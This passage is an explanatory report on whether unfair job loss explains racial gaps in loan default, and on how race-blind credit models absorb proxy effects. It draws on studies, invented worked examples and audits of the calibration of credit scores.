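Quinby and Wettstein found that Black and white men who lose their jobs seem to lose about the same proportion of their earnings, but the same proportional loss does more harm to a household with less savings. Ganong and colleagues measured spending, not missed payments. The best evidence that savings also affect default comes from Gerardi and colleagues. Two-thirds of the defaulting households in their sample didn't have enough liquid assets for a single mortgage payment, compared with about a quarter of all households. Some had probably used up their savings before they defaulted.

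### Income explains little of the racial gap

The evidence so far fits the suspected chain from unfair firing to loan default fairly well, but the largest study of racial differences in missed payments fits it much less well. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had been at least 90 days late on some account in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white Americans.

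Black Americans also earn less on average, so the researchers calculated how much of this 37-point gap income could explain. They took people born between 1978 and 1985 and ranked their household incomes from 2004 to 2008 on a scale of 0 to 100. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among people of the same race, with similar parental income and the same hometown, moving up one point in the income ranking went with a 0.35-point lower chance of delinquency.
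2. White people ranked about 16 points higher than Black people on average.
3. Income therefore explains about 16 × 0.35 = 5.6 points of the gap, or 15% of it.

To explain the whole gap this way, the average ranks would have to be more than 100 points apart, which is impossible on a scale of 0 to 100.

Average income doesn't show how a person's income changes from year to year, so Bakker and colleagues also tracked which tenth of the income distribution each person was in every year. That allows for 100,000 possible five-year histories, but it raised the explained share to only 19%. Adding savings and other wealth raised it to 33% for about 7,200 people who had answered a detailed survey.

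Two further results are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that job loss drives the gap. The gap was still 36 points among people whose income never changed by more than 10% from one year to the next, few of whom can have been out of work for long. It was also 37 points among people who earned over $300,000 in every year, though that group must be small and unusual, since nobody in the sample was older than 30 in 2008.

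Bakker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bartik and colleagues (2024), in which cash payments of $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquencies. If people fell behind mainly because they lacked income, that much money should have visibly reduced delinquencies.

### Parents and hometowns

Parents' credit scores alone explain 37% of the racial gap, more than people's own incomes do. Even among people with similar incomes and wealth, and whose parents were also similar in both, those whose parents had a score of 600 were much more likely to fall behind on payments than those whose parents had a score of 800.

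Where people grow up also affects whether they miss payments. People who grew up in some counties miss far more payments than people who grew up in others, but that might only reflect which families live there. To separate the effect of the county from that of the family, Bakker and colleagues studied children whose families moved once from one county to another. Each extra year of childhood in a county with a delinquency rate one percentage point lower reduced the child's risk of delinquency as an adult by about 0.02 percentage points. Over a full childhood, which the researchers count as lasting until age 25, this adds up to about half of the difference between the two counties.

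Two checks support the view that where children grow up affects how well they repay loans as adults. Moves before a child was born made no difference. When a family with two children moved to a county where people repaid more, the younger child, who spent longer there, repaid more reliably as an adult. Higher adult earnings explained at most about a tenth of the effect. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) gives an example from an earlier version of the study, in which growing up in Bergen County, New Jersey, rather than Baltimore makes a 10-point difference to the chance of having no delinquencies as an adult.

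This half applies only to the gap between hometowns. The evidence on the gap between Black and white people is thinner, and Bakker and colleagues call it suggestive. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and DuPage County, Illinois, repay at similar rates, but Black people from Norfolk repay at a rate 32 points higher than Black people from DuPage. Children who move tend to become more like people of their own race in the new county, in proportion to the time they spend there.

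It is unclear what children pick up from these places. Bakker and colleagues lean towards habits and ways of dealing with money, but stress that this is a hypothesis. Children who grow up where many people fall behind on car loans, for example, are more likely to fall behind on car loans in particular. Textbook financial knowledge does not seem to be the explanation, because in another survey, adjusting for answers to three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification reduced the racial gap only from 18.5 points to 17.7.

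Unfair firing could still be a more distant cause of default. Suppose an employer unfairly fired a Black father in 1990. His credit suffered, he moved the family somewhere cheaper, and in 2008 he could not help his daughter with an overdue phone bill. In this kind of analysis, the effects of that history would be attributed to the parent's credit score and the daughter's hometown, not to her own income. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a model trained on the daughter's record would still learn from the effects of the firing.

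### What the calculation could miss

Bakker and colleagues describe their estimates as upper limits. People with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them pay on time, such as more education, so a simple comparison of richer and poorer people overstates the effect of income. The researchers found that nearly all the observable traits associated with higher income were also associated with better repayment.

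But poor measurement can also make the estimate too low. Ganong and Noel designed their method to address this problem, because a noisy measure of hardship makes hardship look less important than it is. Tax records measure a year's income well but can hide two months without pay if the worker then finds a better job or works overtime to catch up. In Low's survey, more than half of the defaulters who had difficulty paying but reported no substantial fall in income had increased their hours, taken a second job or found a new one. The wealth data have a similar weakness, because they date from 2003 or 2004 while the delinquencies run to 2008.

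The administrative data also leave out unexpected expenses, so Bakker and colleagues surveyed 754 Black and white adults in their twenties online. Black respondents were about five percentage points more likely to have had a surprise childcare or school cost, and the difference was similar for fines or legal expenses. All the surveyed expenses together explained less than 24% of the gaps in repayment. Black respondents also gave money to friends and relatives more often and were less able to borrow from them. One person's lost job could therefore lead to another person's missed payment, although the researchers doubt that this explains much of the gap.

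The age of the people studied also matters. Bakker and colleagues looked at delinquencies between 2016 and 2020, when the same people were in their thirties and early forties, and found that income since 2004 explained 36% of the racial gap. Either lasting differences in earnings matter more than a few years of data can show, or later income reflects other traits that also help people repay.

Even with generous allowances for all this, job loss can't explain most of the gap through its effect on a person's own income and wealth. Job loss is only one reason Black Americans have lower incomes, along with lower pay and longer searches for work, so it must explain less of the gap than income as a whole does.

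### Why both findings can be true

Life events such as losing a job can trigger nearly every mortgage default without explaining why one group defaults more than another. Suppose 20 out of 100 people in each of two groups have a serious setback, and nobody defaults without one. Three of the 20 default in the first group and six in the second. The second group defaults twice as often, but setbacks are equally common in both groups, so they explain none of the gap.

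In the example, the groups differ in what happens after the setback. Real groups could also differ widely in this way, since about four in five of the households that Gerardi and colleagues thought least able to pay were still paying. Possible reasons include savings, help from relatives and habits learned in childhood. Bakker and colleagues reconcile their results with Ganong and Noel's similarly, by suggesting that life events may trigger individual mortgage defaults even if income and wealth explain little of the gap between groups.

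The two studies also cover different debts. At age 30, hardly any of the serious delinquencies are on mortgages. The most common are unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that have gone to debt collectors. In a two-year period, 36% of Black 30-year-olds had one of these delinquencies, and the average amount owed was about $984. Medical bills came next at 24%, then credit cards at 15%, student loans at 14% and car loans at 10%. People may miss a phone bill because they moved house or disputed a charge, and they have much less to lose than if they missed a mortgage payment.

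How much a model's predictions reflect job loss depends on the label used to train it. VantageScore 4.0, the credit score in Bakker and colleagues' data, predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the next two years. A mortgage lender that trains a model on its own loans uses a narrower label, and job loss probably accounts for a larger share of the defaults it records.

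Discrimination at work causes roughly 1% to 5% of Black borrowers' mortgage defaults, if it accounts for the whole racial difference in job loss. Under that assumption, it causes between one in eleven and one in four of Black workers' job losses, depending on the data. The estimate multiplies that share by the share of mortgage defaults caused by unemployment, which was perhaps an eighth to a fifth around 2010. The true figure could be higher, because the unemployment estimate comes from households of all races and Black households have less savings to cover a period without work.

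## How does an unfair firing reach a model that never sees race?

Lenders' files don't show which defaults followed an unfair firing, so it is easiest to trace how one leads to the other with invented numbers. In this example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 white borrowers are equally skilled at work and equally careful with money. After the borrowers take out their loans, employers fire 4% of each group for cause, and another 8% of the Black borrowers and 2% of the white borrowers without cause. Of those who lose their jobs, 30% default, compared with 5% of everyone else.

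| Invented example | Black borrowers | White borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fired for cause | 40 | 40 |
| Fired without cause | 80 | 20 |
| Defaults after a firing (30%) | 36 | 18 |
| Defaults among everyone else (5%) | 44 | 47 |
| All defaults | 80 (8.0%) | 65 (6.5%) |

The gap in default rates equals the difference in job loss times the rise in default that job loss brings:

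(0.12 − 0.06) × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

The 5% risk that everyone faces and the firings for cause cancel out. The formula assumes that losing a job raises the risk of default by the same amount in both groups. If Black borrowers had less savings and 35% of those fired defaulted, the default rate for Black borrowers would be 8.6% and the gap would grow to 2.1 points.

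The example exaggerates the effect to make it visible. If employers had fired Black borrowers without cause only as often as white borrowers, there would have been 15 fewer Black defaults, or 19% of the total. Evidence on mortgages suggests a share of roughly 1% to 5%. Job loss raises the default rate by 25 percentage points in the example, but by only about 7 points in the households that Gerardi and colleagues studied. With a 7-point increase, the gap between the groups would be about 0.4 points.

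### The employer's label and the lender's label

Suppose a company trains a model on these people's personnel files to predict which job applicants it would later fire. The label is "was dismissed", and the base rates are 12% for Black workers and 6% for white workers, even though the two groups are equally good at their jobs. Now suppose someone reviews every firing and keeps the label only where the worker's conduct or performance justified it. The base rate becomes 4% for both groups, so there is no longer a racial gap for the model to learn.

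That review would be difficult, because the files seldom show whether there was cause. It would also fail under the unequal monitoring that Cavounidis and colleagues describe. If employers caught only half of the white workers who deserved dismissal, the reviewed labels would show dismissal rates of 4% for Black workers and 2% for white workers.

A lender that reviewed its own files would find nothing to correct, because the 80 Black borrowers and 65 white borrowers really did default. It can't use the firings as a feature either, because they happened after it made the loans, and nobody knows whether an employer will fire a new applicant.

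Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that the source of a gap in a model's decisions should be identified before anyone tries to fix it. The gap may come from the outcome the model's builders chose to predict, from the inputs they supplied, or from a real difference between groups that existed before the model. The employer's gap comes from the chosen outcome, while the lender's comes from a real but unjust difference between groups.

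The lender could still choose another label, such as "defaulted for a reason other than an unfair firing". Both groups would then have a rate of 6% under that label. But the lender would expect 120 defaults among the 2,000 borrowers and get 145, because its model would predict defaults for a fairer labour market than the one its borrowers work in.

### One postcode is enough

The lender now removes race from its files and trains a model on a single feature, the borrower's postcode, which is either Eastside or Westside. Eastside is home to 80% of the Black borrowers and 20% of the white ones, and the rest live in Westside. Location has no effect on repayment, so Black borrowers default at 8.0% and white borrowers at 6.5% in both postcodes.

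| Invented example | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| White borrowers | 200 | 800 |
| Defaults by Black borrowers (8.0%) | 64 | 16 |
| Defaults by white borrowers (6.5%) | 13 | 52 |
| Default rate, and the model's prediction | 7.7% | 6.8% |

If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 7%, and new applicants resemble the old borrowers, it refuses everyone in Eastside, including 80% of all Black applicants and 20% of all white applicants. Of the 800 Black applicants it refuses, 736 (92%) would have repaid.

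If employers had fired Black workers without cause at the same rate as white workers, both postcodes would have had a default rate of 6.5% and the lender would have approved everyone. The higher firing rate leads to fifteen extra defaults, and because of them the lender refuses all thousand Eastside applicants. Employers will fire 68 of those applicants without cause. The other 932 include 196 white applicants.

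Much of the harm comes from the cut-off. The average predicted risk is 7.52% for Black applicants and 6.98% for white applicants, a gap of 0.54 points, or about a third of the real gap in default. The model can give only two scores, and the cut-off falls between them, which turns this small gap into a fourfold difference in refusals. The lender would refuse nobody with a cut-off of 8% and everybody with a cut-off of 6.5%. A lender that approved everyone but charged riskier borrowers more interest would do less harm to each person in Eastside. A real model uses many features and produces a wide range of scores, so a shift of half a point would usually move far fewer people across the cut-off.

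The amount of data matters too. With a thousand borrowers in each postcode, a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance, but with a million in each, it would be unmistakable. Large lenders are therefore more likely than small ones to detect small effects of discrimination.

### Understating Black risk while refusing more Black applicants

The model underestimates the risk of lending to Black applicants. It predicts that 7.7% of those in Eastside and 6.8% of those in Westside will default, but 8.0% do in both places. It overestimates the risk for white applicants, 6.5% of whom default. A lender accused of discrimination could truthfully reply that it scores Black applicants more leniently than their repayment records justify, even though it refuses four times as many Black applicants as white applicants.

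Both facts have the same cause. The model can't distinguish Black from white applicants within a postcode, so it assigns them all the local average default risk. That average understates the risk of Black applicants and overstates the risk of white applicants. But the lender bases its decisions on that average, and most Black applicants live in postcodes where it is higher.

A model that included race as a feature would predict 8.0% for every Black applicant and 6.5% for every white one. With the same cut-off, the lender would refuse all the Black applicants and none of the white ones. Removing race therefore helps 200 Black applicants in this example, but it doesn't achieve the lender's aim of making the decision independent of race.

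The lender's mistakes also differ by race. It refuses 80% of Black applicants who would repay, compared with 20% of white applicants who would repay. It approves 20% of Black applicants who would default, compared with 80% of white applicants who would default. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) shows that this pattern is typical of uncertain predictions. Groups with worse average outcomes usually have more of their good candidates rejected, while groups with better averages have more of their bad candidates accepted. Leaving demographic variables out of the data does not correct this.

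### How a feature stands in for race

The postcode has no effect on repayment, yet living in Eastside adds 0.9 points to an applicant's predicted risk. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use a standard result from statistics, the formula for omitted-variable bias, to show where such a number comes from. When a model leaves out race, the weight on a feature that correlates with race becomes

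*β*₂ + *β*₃ × *α*

Here *β*₂ is the feature's own effect, meaning how much it changes the predicted outcome among people of the same race. The second term, the proxy effect, is the product of *β*₃ and *α*, where *β*₃ is the difference in outcome between Black and white people with the same value of the feature, and *α* measures how closely the feature tracks race.

For the postcode, *β*₂ is zero and *β*₃ is 1.5 points. Eastside's borrowers are 80% Black and Westside's are 20% Black, so *α* is 0.6. The weight is 0 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 points, which is the difference between the two predictions. If a factory in Eastside had closed and raised everyone's risk there by 0.5 points, the weight would be 1.4 points, and the lender could not tell from its race-blind model that 0.9 points of it came from race.

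This can happen without anyone designing it, because training adjusts the weights to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and a feature that separates the two groups improves the fit whenever the groups' outcomes differ. The proxy effect disappears only if race doesn't predict the outcome once the other features are known, or if the feature doesn't correlate with race.

In practice, it is hard to decide which features count as proxies. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, finds two tests in earlier proposals, which some people use separately and others together. A feature is a proxy under the first test if it correlates highly with the protected characteristic, and under the second if it has no predictive value apart from that correlation. The invented postcode meets both tests, but real postcodes may not, because they also carry information about things like local house prices, which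 affect whether people default. Most features that lenders use similarly mix information about the protected characteristic with other predictive information, and in most cases nobody can cleanly separate the two.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, use a narrower definition. They count a practice that harms one group more as proxy discrimination only if it is useful partly because it harms that group more. The Eastside rule qualifies, because the postcode helps to predict default only by separating Black from white borrowers. Prince and Schwarcz also describe cases in which the protected characteristic itself stands in for something missing from the data. Here, the postcode stands in for race, which predicts default only because it predicts who will lose a job.

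Suppose the lender could predict exactly whom employers would fire. It would estimate the risk of default at 30% for those people and 5% for everyone else, and knowing an applicant's race or postcode would not improve the estimate. It would refuse 12% of Black applicants and 6% of white ones, instead of 80% and 20%. The racial gap would shrink and far fewer people would be refused, but the lender would now refuse everyone whom an employer was going to fire unfairly.

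### Why deleting the postcode fails

A lender could fix the problem in the invented example by deleting the postcode as well as race, but only because the model has no other features.

Suppose the file also contains 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether someone rents, has changed jobs recently or has little in the bank. Each applies to 60% of the Black borrowers and 40% of the white ones. Each feature is only weakly linked to race, and many compliance officers would allow any of them. But about 80% of the Black borrowers have nine or more of the 17, compared with about 20% of the white borrowers. A lender that sorted people by whether they had at least nine would reproduce the Eastside rule almost exactly, with the same predicted risks and the same refusals.

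This calculation assumes that within each racial group, having one feature doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Real features overlap, so a lender would need more of them than the calculation suggests. But some are also stronger than it assumes, such as the shortage of liquid savings that Ganong, Jones and colleagues measured.

A feature that doesn't help predict a characteristic on its own can still help reveal it when combined with another feature. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine that equal shares of men and women own pets, but that pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. Pet ownership alone then doesn't help predict a person's sex, but salary and pet ownership together predict it better than salary alone.

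Chockler and Halpern conclude that a regulator has to check sets of features, not just single ones. They would let the regulator approve some features that correlate with a protected characteristic, such as salary, if the bank showed a business need for them. The regulator would then test whether any set of the remaining features improves a guess about the characteristic by more than a chosen threshold. Seventeen features form more than 131,000 possible sets, and each added feature doubles the number, but Chockler and Halpern expect the task to be manageable in practice. The bank would also have to ask every applicant about their race, because nobody can test whether features stand in for race without that information.

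In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson likewise look for proxies in the behaviour of a model's components, starting with the components that correlate closely with the protected characteristic.

Gillis tested the same idea on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. She removed applicants' ages from the data and used the remaining variables to predict whether each applicant was older or younger than the local median. She did the same for marital status. The predictions scored 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on either ground. Gillis also reports that ordinary loan variables identified Black applicants more accurately than their postcodes did, so a lender that deletes postcodes, the best-known proxy for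 race, may be removing one of the weaker proxies.

Gillis then simulated a lender that predicts default. The median predicted risk was higher for non-white than for white borrowers, even after she removed race and then the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap shrank, partly because a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar scores. The Boston data contain no defaults, so she simulated them using a model of which applications lenders had rejected. If those lenders discriminated, her simulated defaults would include some of their discrimination. Her experiment is therefore good evidence that loan files contain enough information to infer protected characteristics, but it can't show how large the gap in predicted risk would be for real borrowers.

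Such information doesn't always affect decisions. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) tested models for unequal treatment of men and women. Most passed once gender was no longer a feature, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. Those models can combine features in complicated ways, which is often necessary to infer a missing characteristic. In the United States, race may also be easier to infer from financial data than gender, because neighbourhoods and wealth differ so much by race.

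Policing inputs has still appealed to regulators. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have let a lender defend its algorithm by showing that no input was a close proxy for a protected characteristic. A lender could have removed its postcodes, kept the 17 weaker features, and claimed to have complied. The department dropped that part from the final rule in 2020.

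### When leaving out race creates a gap

So far, removing race has helped Black applicants a little, but it can also hurt them. Suppose the same 2,000 people apply for new loans a few years later, and the form asks whether an employer has fired them. This time, assume that people fired for cause are careless with bills as well as at work, and 20% of them default. Everyone else, including those whom employers fired unfairly, defaults 5% of the time. The two racial groups are then equally risky, with 56 defaults each.

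A past firing is weaker evidence of default risk for a Black applicant than for a white one. Among applicants with a firing on their record, employers fired 80 of the 120 Black applicants without cause, but only 20 of the 60 white applicants. In this group, 10% of the Black applicants and 15% of the white applicants default. A race-blind model must give them all the same prediction, 11.7%, so a lender with a cut-off of 11% refuses all of them. If the model could weigh a firing differently for each race, the lender would refuse only the 60 white applicants.

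Gillis calls an input like this one *biased measurement*. It resembles label bias, but the error is in a feature rather than the outcome. In her example, colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Not having a degree is then weaker evidence of low ability for them than for white people, so a race-blind model will overstate minority applicants' risk. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, teachers write worse recommendation letters for students of one race, and only a model with access to race can learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest.

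Gillis contrasts this with *biased world* inputs, the counterpart of historical bias, such as a low income that results from discrimination at work. More data can help with biased measurement. For example, a credit score that counts mortgage payments but ignores rent undervalues reliable tenants, and a lender can fix that by collecting rent records. But more data and more powerful models may widen the gaps that come from a biased world, because they separate people more finely by disadvantages that actually affect repayment.

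An unfair firing can make a competent worker look unreliable on an application form. It can also empty the worker's bank account, and the low balance does predict missed payments. Removing race from the model's inputs makes the first problem worse and only partly hides the second. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, also warn that forbidding inputs does not guarantee equal prices and can widen the differences. Nobody can tell from a model's list of features which effect will be larger.

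### Separating a feature's own effect from its proxy effect

If proxy effects arise because race is missing when the model learns its weights, one remedy is to put race back at that stage. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that Yang and Dobbie describe in two steps:

1. **Estimate with race.** The analyst trains the model on all the features, including race. Because race now has its own weight, the other features no longer pick up its effect.
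2. **Predict without it.** When scoring applicants, the analyst gives everybody the same value for race, namely the average in the population. Two people who differ only in race then get the same score.

In the postcode example, the first step gives race a weight of 1.5 points and the postcode a weight of zero. Half the population is Black, so the second step gives everyone 6.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 7.25%, with no Eastside penalty. If the factory closure had added half a point of real risk in Eastside, the method would have kept that half point and removed the other 0.9.

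The lender does lose by this, because every applicant now has the same predicted default risk of 7.25%. A cut-off of 7% would refuse all 2,000 applicants, so to stay in business the lender would have to raise the cut-off and lend to them all. Then 7.25% of its loans would default, compared with 6.8% when it lent only in Westside. In the invented example, the postcode's predictive power came entirely from race, so the method removed all of it. Real features usually have some predictive power that doesn't come from race, and Pope and Sydnor found that their method allowed more accurate predictions than banning the contentious variables outright. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers for help in finding jobs.

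The method does not remove every racial gap, and a hypothetical example from Yang and Dobbie shows how much can remain. A court wants to predict which of 100 defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, will miss a hearing. Eight in ten of the Black defendants and three in ten of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a model without race, a record adds 70.7 points to the predicted risk. When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 points, so the other 16.6 points were a proxy effect, with the record standing in for race.

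| Yang and Dobbie's invented example | Average predicted risk, Black | Average predicted risk, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses race | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Model leaves out race | 67% | 32% | 35 points |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | 64% | 37% | 27 points |

The remaining 27 points come from the criminal record itself, which predicts missed hearings among defendants of the same race. If police arrest Black people more readily, the record will reflect that, and Pope and Sydnor's method will not correct it, because the method only stops a feature from standing in for race. The same goes for loans if unfair firings have left many Black households with little savings. People with little savings default more often whatever their race, so the model will keep a weight on savings, and Black applicants will still have higher risk scores on average.

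*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, questions whether race can be separated from its so-called proxies, arguing that they help to create each other. On that view, living in Eastside is part of what being Black has meant in a segregated city, so a formula that assigns some of the effect to race and the rest to place makes a distinction that doesn't exist in people's lives. This is a fair objection to reading too much into the formula, but a lender can still use it to calculate how its scores would change if the weights came only from comparisons within each race.

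A more practical difficulty is that modern models don't have stable weights. A later paper, *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (Gillis, 2024), examines this approach in machine learning. Many machine-learning models use *regularisation*, a penalty for relying on too many features. If race and postcode carry much the same information, a model may put its weight on race in one training run and on postcode in another, and predict about equally well both times. Giving everyone the same value for race removes the gap in the first case but changes nothing in the second. Gillis found that such differences between models led to meaningfully different outcomes for borrowers.

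Using race to train a lending model, even to reduce disparities, may also be illegal because it may itself count as disparate treatment. Gillis concludes more broadly that regulators should spend less effort deciding which inputs a lender may use and should test the resulting loans and prices, including whether applicants in similar financial positions get similar offers.

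## What do audits of real credit models find?

The invented lender's model underestimated the risk of lending to Black applicants while refusing four times as many of them as white applicants. Real credit models seem to make the same error. The clearest evidence comes from calibration tests, which compare outcomes for people of different races with the same score.

### At the same score, Black borrowers fall behind more often

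Bakker and colleagues looked up the 2016 VantageScore 4.0 credit scores of people born between 1978 and 1985 and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on any account by 2020. Among people with a score of 650, the share who fell behind was 61% for Black people, 52% for Hispanic people, 47% for white people and 39% for Asian people. If the score were calibrated for each group, these figures would be the same. A lender that relies on the score will therefore underestimate how often Black borrowers with a 650 fall behind.

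The score is designed to predict only two years ahead, so some of the gap measured over four years could have opened up after the second year. But the Federal Reserve found a gap in the same direction after only 18 months, in about 200,000 credit reports from 2003.

The score has a similar error by class. Among people with a score of 650, 54% of those from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43% of those from the richest fifth. The racial error is largest among young people. Black 25-year-olds are 23% more likely to fall behind than white 25-year-olds with the same score, because the racial gap in missed payments appears before credit files have recorded much of it. By age 30 the files include more of this gap and the error is smaller, but it never disappears.

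Black Americans' average credit score was still low in 2020, at 621, compared with 719 for white Americans. Lenders typically call only scores above 660 "prime." Bakker and colleagues estimate that the gap would grow from about 100 points to about 130 if scores also used race to predict repayment.

Among people in their twenties in 2008, records of late payments, debts in collection and bankruptcies accounted for 65% of the gap in scores. At most another 12% came from parents adding their children to existing credit cards. The child gets the benefit of the card's history, so the practice favours children of parents with good credit.

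### Why VantageScore found no such gap

VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about the same score. The company divided scores into 17 bands and tested whether Black borrowers in each band defaulted at a different rate from borrowers overall. It did the same for Hispanic borrowers and ran separate tests for credit cards and first mortgages. None of the 68 tests found a significant difference.

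VantageScore did not know anyone's race, so it used census data on each person's postcode instead. Bakker and colleagues had people's own answers to the census. When they repeated a later VantageScore analysis using postcodes, as the company had, they got the company's result. They concluded that the use of postcodes was the main reason for the disagreement.

Comparing postcodes can hide part of a racial gap because most postcodes contain people of several races. Suppose that at a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fall behind on their loans, wherever they live. In a postcode that is 60% Black and 40% white, the overall rate is 0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 47 = 55.4%. In one that is 20% Black and 80% white, it is 49.8%. A researcher who compares the two postcodes will see a gap of 5.6 percentage points instead of the 14-point gap between Black and white people.

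This dilution shrinks the gap but does not remove it, so whether a test detects the gap also depends on how strict the test is. VantageScore's threshold for a significant difference, 8.844, matches a standard correction for running 17 tests at once. The usual threshold for a single test is 3.84. Nine of the 68 published results exceed 3.84, whereas chance alone would produce three or four. Eight of the nine are for Black borrowers. The test statistics don't show the direction of these differences, but they give some reason to doubt that the default rates were really equal.

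### Noisy scores and thin files

A score can also fail a group by being less accurate for its members. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this among US mortgage applicants, using an earlier version of VantageScore and the credit records of 50 million people. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, in the next two years.

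Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy by how often the score ranks a person who later defaults as riskier than one who doesn't. By this measure, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and put all minorities in one group, so the figure for Black applicants alone could be higher or lower.

Their data also show different default rates for different groups at the same score, as Bakker and colleagues found. But their simulations show that this can happen even if the score's errors don't favour either group. Suppose the average default risk is 12% for Black applicants and 6% for white applicants, and that the score is a rough estimate of each person's risk. Some applicants whose score implies a 6% risk are riskier than that, and others are safer. A larger share of Black applicants have a true risk above 6%,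 so a larger share of the Black applicants with that score are riskier than it implies. As a group, they will default more often than white applicants with the same score.

According to Bakker and colleagues, a later version of the study found no calibration gap among mortgage applicants. One possible reason is that mortgage applicants are a select group. Bakker and colleagues cite work by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo that found a gap of only 41 points between Black and white applicants' scores. If the groups differ less in average risk, noise creates a smaller gap in default rates at each score. But the evidence on mortgages is mixed. Bakker and colleagues also cite two older studies that found Black borrowers fell behind on mortgages more often than white borrowers with similar scores.

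Blattner and Nelson then looked for the source of the noise and found that the data were a bigger problem than the model. They trained several models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from their credit files. Training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight should help if a model fits the white majority best, but neither changed the gap in accuracy much. The score's accuracy rises from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts to 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Minority applicants are about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. They are also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes the next default harder to predict. Differences like these in the files explain about half the gap in accuracy.

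Thin files may matter less outside the mortgage market. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, Black Americans have had about 10 accounts on average and white Americans about 11.

The unexplained half is concentrated among people with no past default. In this group, a first default is harder to predict for minority borrowers. Blattner and Nelson suspected that minority borrowers might use payday lenders that don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not help. They also suggest that minority workers' incomes may be more exposed to shocks. An unfair firing would be such a shock, since nothing in a credit file would predict it.

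Noise does the most harm to reliable borrowers who can't prove they are reliable. Using a model of how lenders decide, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the score equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in mortgage approvals. The rest would remain because their calculation doesn't change the groups' underlying risks or causes of those risks such as discrimination at work. In an article from Stanford's business school, Blattner describes the data as "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons".

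### An audit of 79,251 loans

Calibration tests compare predictions with defaults, but an audit can also compare a lender's profits across groups. A lender that judges risk correctly and sets interest rates to match should earn about the same return on loans to every group. If it earns more from one group, it is probably charging that group too much for its risk. The economist Gary Becker proposed this test, and Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied it to a large US online lending platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*.

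The platform makes unsecured personal loans and uses software to decide every approval and set every price. Coots and colleagues obtained records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and every feature the platform's model used. US lenders may not ask applicants for their race on such loans, so the platform used a standard method to estimate it from surnames and places of residence.

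The platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It also earned less from men (8.3%) than from women (9.1%). Black borrowers and men were therefore getting relatively cheap loans for their risk.

Default rates alone would not have shown this. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. The approved applicants in one group might have an average risk of 4%, and those in another 7%. Borrowers in the second group will default more often even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

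Coots and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the lower return and found evidence against both. The first was that the platform aimed for lower returns on safer loans than on riskier ones. But it had set higher targets for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to Black borrowers. The second was that Black borrowers were better at turning down bad offers. But the gap remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they requested.

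The most likely cause is the platform's risk model. The platform would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a race-blind and gender-blind model on the same features. Their model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's actual prices fit this explanation, since Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate.

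They then trained a second model that used race and gender and was calibrated for every group. They calculated how using it would change the platform's decisions.

| Group | Annual return on 2019 loans | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | About +1 point | Almost none |
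| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | Almost none |

A lender could not lawfully use this second model. It was also barely better at telling individual borrowers apart, with an accuracy of 0.667 compared with 0.665 for the blind model. Including race corrected the group averages but added very little information about which members of a group would default.

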